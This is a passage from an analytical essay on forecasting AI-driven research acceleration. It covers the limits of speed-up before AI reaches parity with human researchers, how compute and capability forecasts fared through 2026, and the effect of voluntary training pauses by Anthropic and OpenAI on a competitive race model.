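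Unlike the earlier steps, the last one applies only after AI systems can together do almost all of the thinking that research requires, a point that MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity with human researchers. Under most definitions, a system that can do this is AGI or very close to it. They specify in a note that the decade they have in mind begins soon after parity, not in 2025.

Before parity, extra copies of a model help only with the tasks it can do. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work on a research project and people must do the other 20%. If 25 times as many copies make the AI's part 25 times as fast, the project goes

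1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/25) = 4.3 times as fast.

Another 25-fold increase makes the project only 5.0 times as fast, because the work left to people now takes nearly all the time. If AI could do the whole project, the two increases would make it 25 and then 625 times as fast. A very large number of AI systems is therefore much less useful when they all lack the same skill.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it fairly likely within years. Their main reason is that training should grow by at least as much again as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4 before scaling reaches its physical limits. This assumes that scaling, perhaps with AI helping to improve methods, leads to AGI, which LeCun and Sutskever doubt. Someone who thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by some date can think this route has at most about a 5% chance of producing a century of progress in a decade by then,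 however strongly they believe in the growth factors.

Smaller accelerations can happen before parity. The speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Doubling one company's pace is a large gain by ordinary standards, but it is far less than a tenfold increase in the pace of the world's technological progress.

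### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of compute have a mixed record. The trend in OpenAI's 2018 "AI and Compute" pointed to far more compute than anyone went on to use. The slower trend in Epoch AI's 2024 study, fourfold growth a year, was more accurate at first. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so fourfold annual growth would put the largest training run at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used almost exactly that much, and lists it as the largest known run.

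Reaching 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by the end of 2030 would take another 400-fold increase, but outsiders can't tell how fast the largest runs must grow to get there. Measured from Grok 4, the required growth is about threefold a year, slower than the trend. If nobody trains a larger model before the end of 2026, it rises to about 4.5-fold a year for the remaining four years.

Calculations based on model names were further off. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed in a footnote that GPT-6 would use around 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP if training compute kept growing at its historical rate. OpenAI hasn't published the figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but it must have been far lower. At the end of 2025 the company had chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Running all of them at their theoretical maximum speed for three months would have produced roughly 2.6 × 10<sup>28</sup>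 FLOP, and real training runs use only part of a company's chips at a fraction of that speed.

Forecasts of AI ability have tended to be too cautious, at least in mathematics and software. In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI to help mathematicians formalise their proof sketches by 2030. By October 2026, AI had refuted a central hypothesis of computer science and produced a computer-checked proof. MacAskill and Moorhouse extended METR's trend in task length to predict that models would do many month-long tasks between 2028 and 2031. A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and the Mythos preview reached roughly 16 hours in spring 2026. If task length doubled every seven months, a model would reach 170 hours in about two years, at the early end of that range. At the recent faster pace, it would take less than a year.

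The largest known run has therefore grown no faster than forecasters expected, while abilities that a computer can check have improved faster than expected. The difference came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better methods, which forecasts based on the size of training runs largely missed. A shortfall in training compute is thus weaker evidence against large gains than it would have seemed in 2024. Calculations like the one with 12 points per tenfold step are also less trustworthy, because they may have succeeded through errors that cancel out. Forecasts about routine work have been tested less, since few of them named a measure and a date.

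### Slowing down on purpose

All these forecasts assume that developers will use the compute they can get, but in late 2026 two of the leading companies temporarily chose not to.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January 2027 instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei wants the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if progress on safety is too slow. He denies that any particular incident prompted the decision. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that the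 pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Pauses of this length hardly affect a forecast of how capable the best models will be in 2030. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows about 1.4-fold in six weeks, which adds less than two points in the worked example. Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore matter a great deal to which company leads.

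Both companies want rules that would last longer. OpenAI proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and these limits would rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the main test at the first would be whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors' capabilities, and Amodei suggests that a law could initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would delay the AI assistance that METR thinks caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, without restricting compute.

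Competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which companies gain from arriving first but share the risk of a catastrophe. Three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to research, they take 69 months. If only one company restrains itself, its rivals slow down only partly. The White House accord that six companies signed in September requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. These durations are illustrations rather than predictions, because the scenario already assumes something close to AGI and Gan took several inputs from another group's judgments.

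In the model, the stock of chips keeps growing however a company uses it, so a company that holds back reaches each later stage with more compute. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays the end of the 18-month period by only about four months. A deliberate slowdown therefore differs from a shortage of money or electricity, which would slow the growth of compute itself. If developers held capability down for two years under a government limit but kept buying chips, models could improve very quickly once governments lifted the limit and developers used the accumulated compute.
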